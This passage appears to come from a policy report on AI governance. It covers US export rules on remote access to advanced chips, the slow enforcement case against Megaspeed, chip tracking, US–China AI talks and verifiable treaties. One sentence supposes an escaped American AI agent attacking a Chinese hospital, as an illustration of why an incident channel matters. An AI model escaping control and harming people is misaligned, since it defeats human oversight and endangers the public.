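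The Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap on 16 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked data centres and to access through intermediaries. Chip sellers are expected to keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers.

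The limit is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed used above, 750 chips would take over ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule is therefore strict enough to catch a company that rents one site for a frontier training run. A company could still try to rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres, which would be less convenient for training but good enough for running finished models.

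The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days after the rule takes effect to obtain a licence.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A court could therefore strike the rule down unless Congress acts.

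The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and major Nvidia customer, shows how slow enforcement can be. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted chips to China. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reports that officials asked for its sales records in May 2025. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents pursued the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that it then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

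The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, after press reports had turned the company's links to Nvidia into a political scandal. Megaspeed now needs a licence for American exports, which officials will probably refuse. The company denies breaking the law. The department had not blacklisted anyone since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and had held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

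These failures partly support Koonin, who expects countries to get round export controls by going through third countries and developing their own technology. But the evasion left evidence that investigators could look for. Import figures showed where the chips were going, and Nvidia's advanced B300 chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The main weakness in the Megaspeed case was enforcement, since American officials suspected the company for about two years before they acted.

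Better tracking of chips may help enforcement. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Members of Congress from both parties want to add chip restrictions to this year's defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

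Belfield would use access to chips as an incentive as well as a penalty. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. This would give other governments a reason to accept inspection. The incentive would weaken as China learned to make better chips, and the agreement would also require the United States to turn down profitable sales, which the country has not done consistently.

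### Talks between the United States and China

A treaty would do little without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Axios reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The American side calls the talks a dialogue on "super intelligence", while China's statement calls them an AI dialogue.

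An incident channel between the United States and China could prevent a misunderstanding, for example if an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital and the Chinese government mistook the attack for a military operation. It wouldn't let either country inspect the other's data centres or require either to limit what its companies train.

Specialists disagree about how much further to go. Koonin describes two other Hoover Institution papers. In one, the historian Niall Ferguson argues that the AI race is dangerous enough to justify moving quickly to a détente between the two countries, built on AI arms control. In the other, Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues consider past arms control a poor model and propose that allied countries build defences together.

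The treaties suggest starting with what each side can check. An agreement to declare the largest training sites and let inspectors count their chips would be more realistic than a ban on dangerous research, which could take place in any office. Such an agreement would miss smaller projects and undeclared sites, and inspectors would still need a way to tell what the declared chips were used for.
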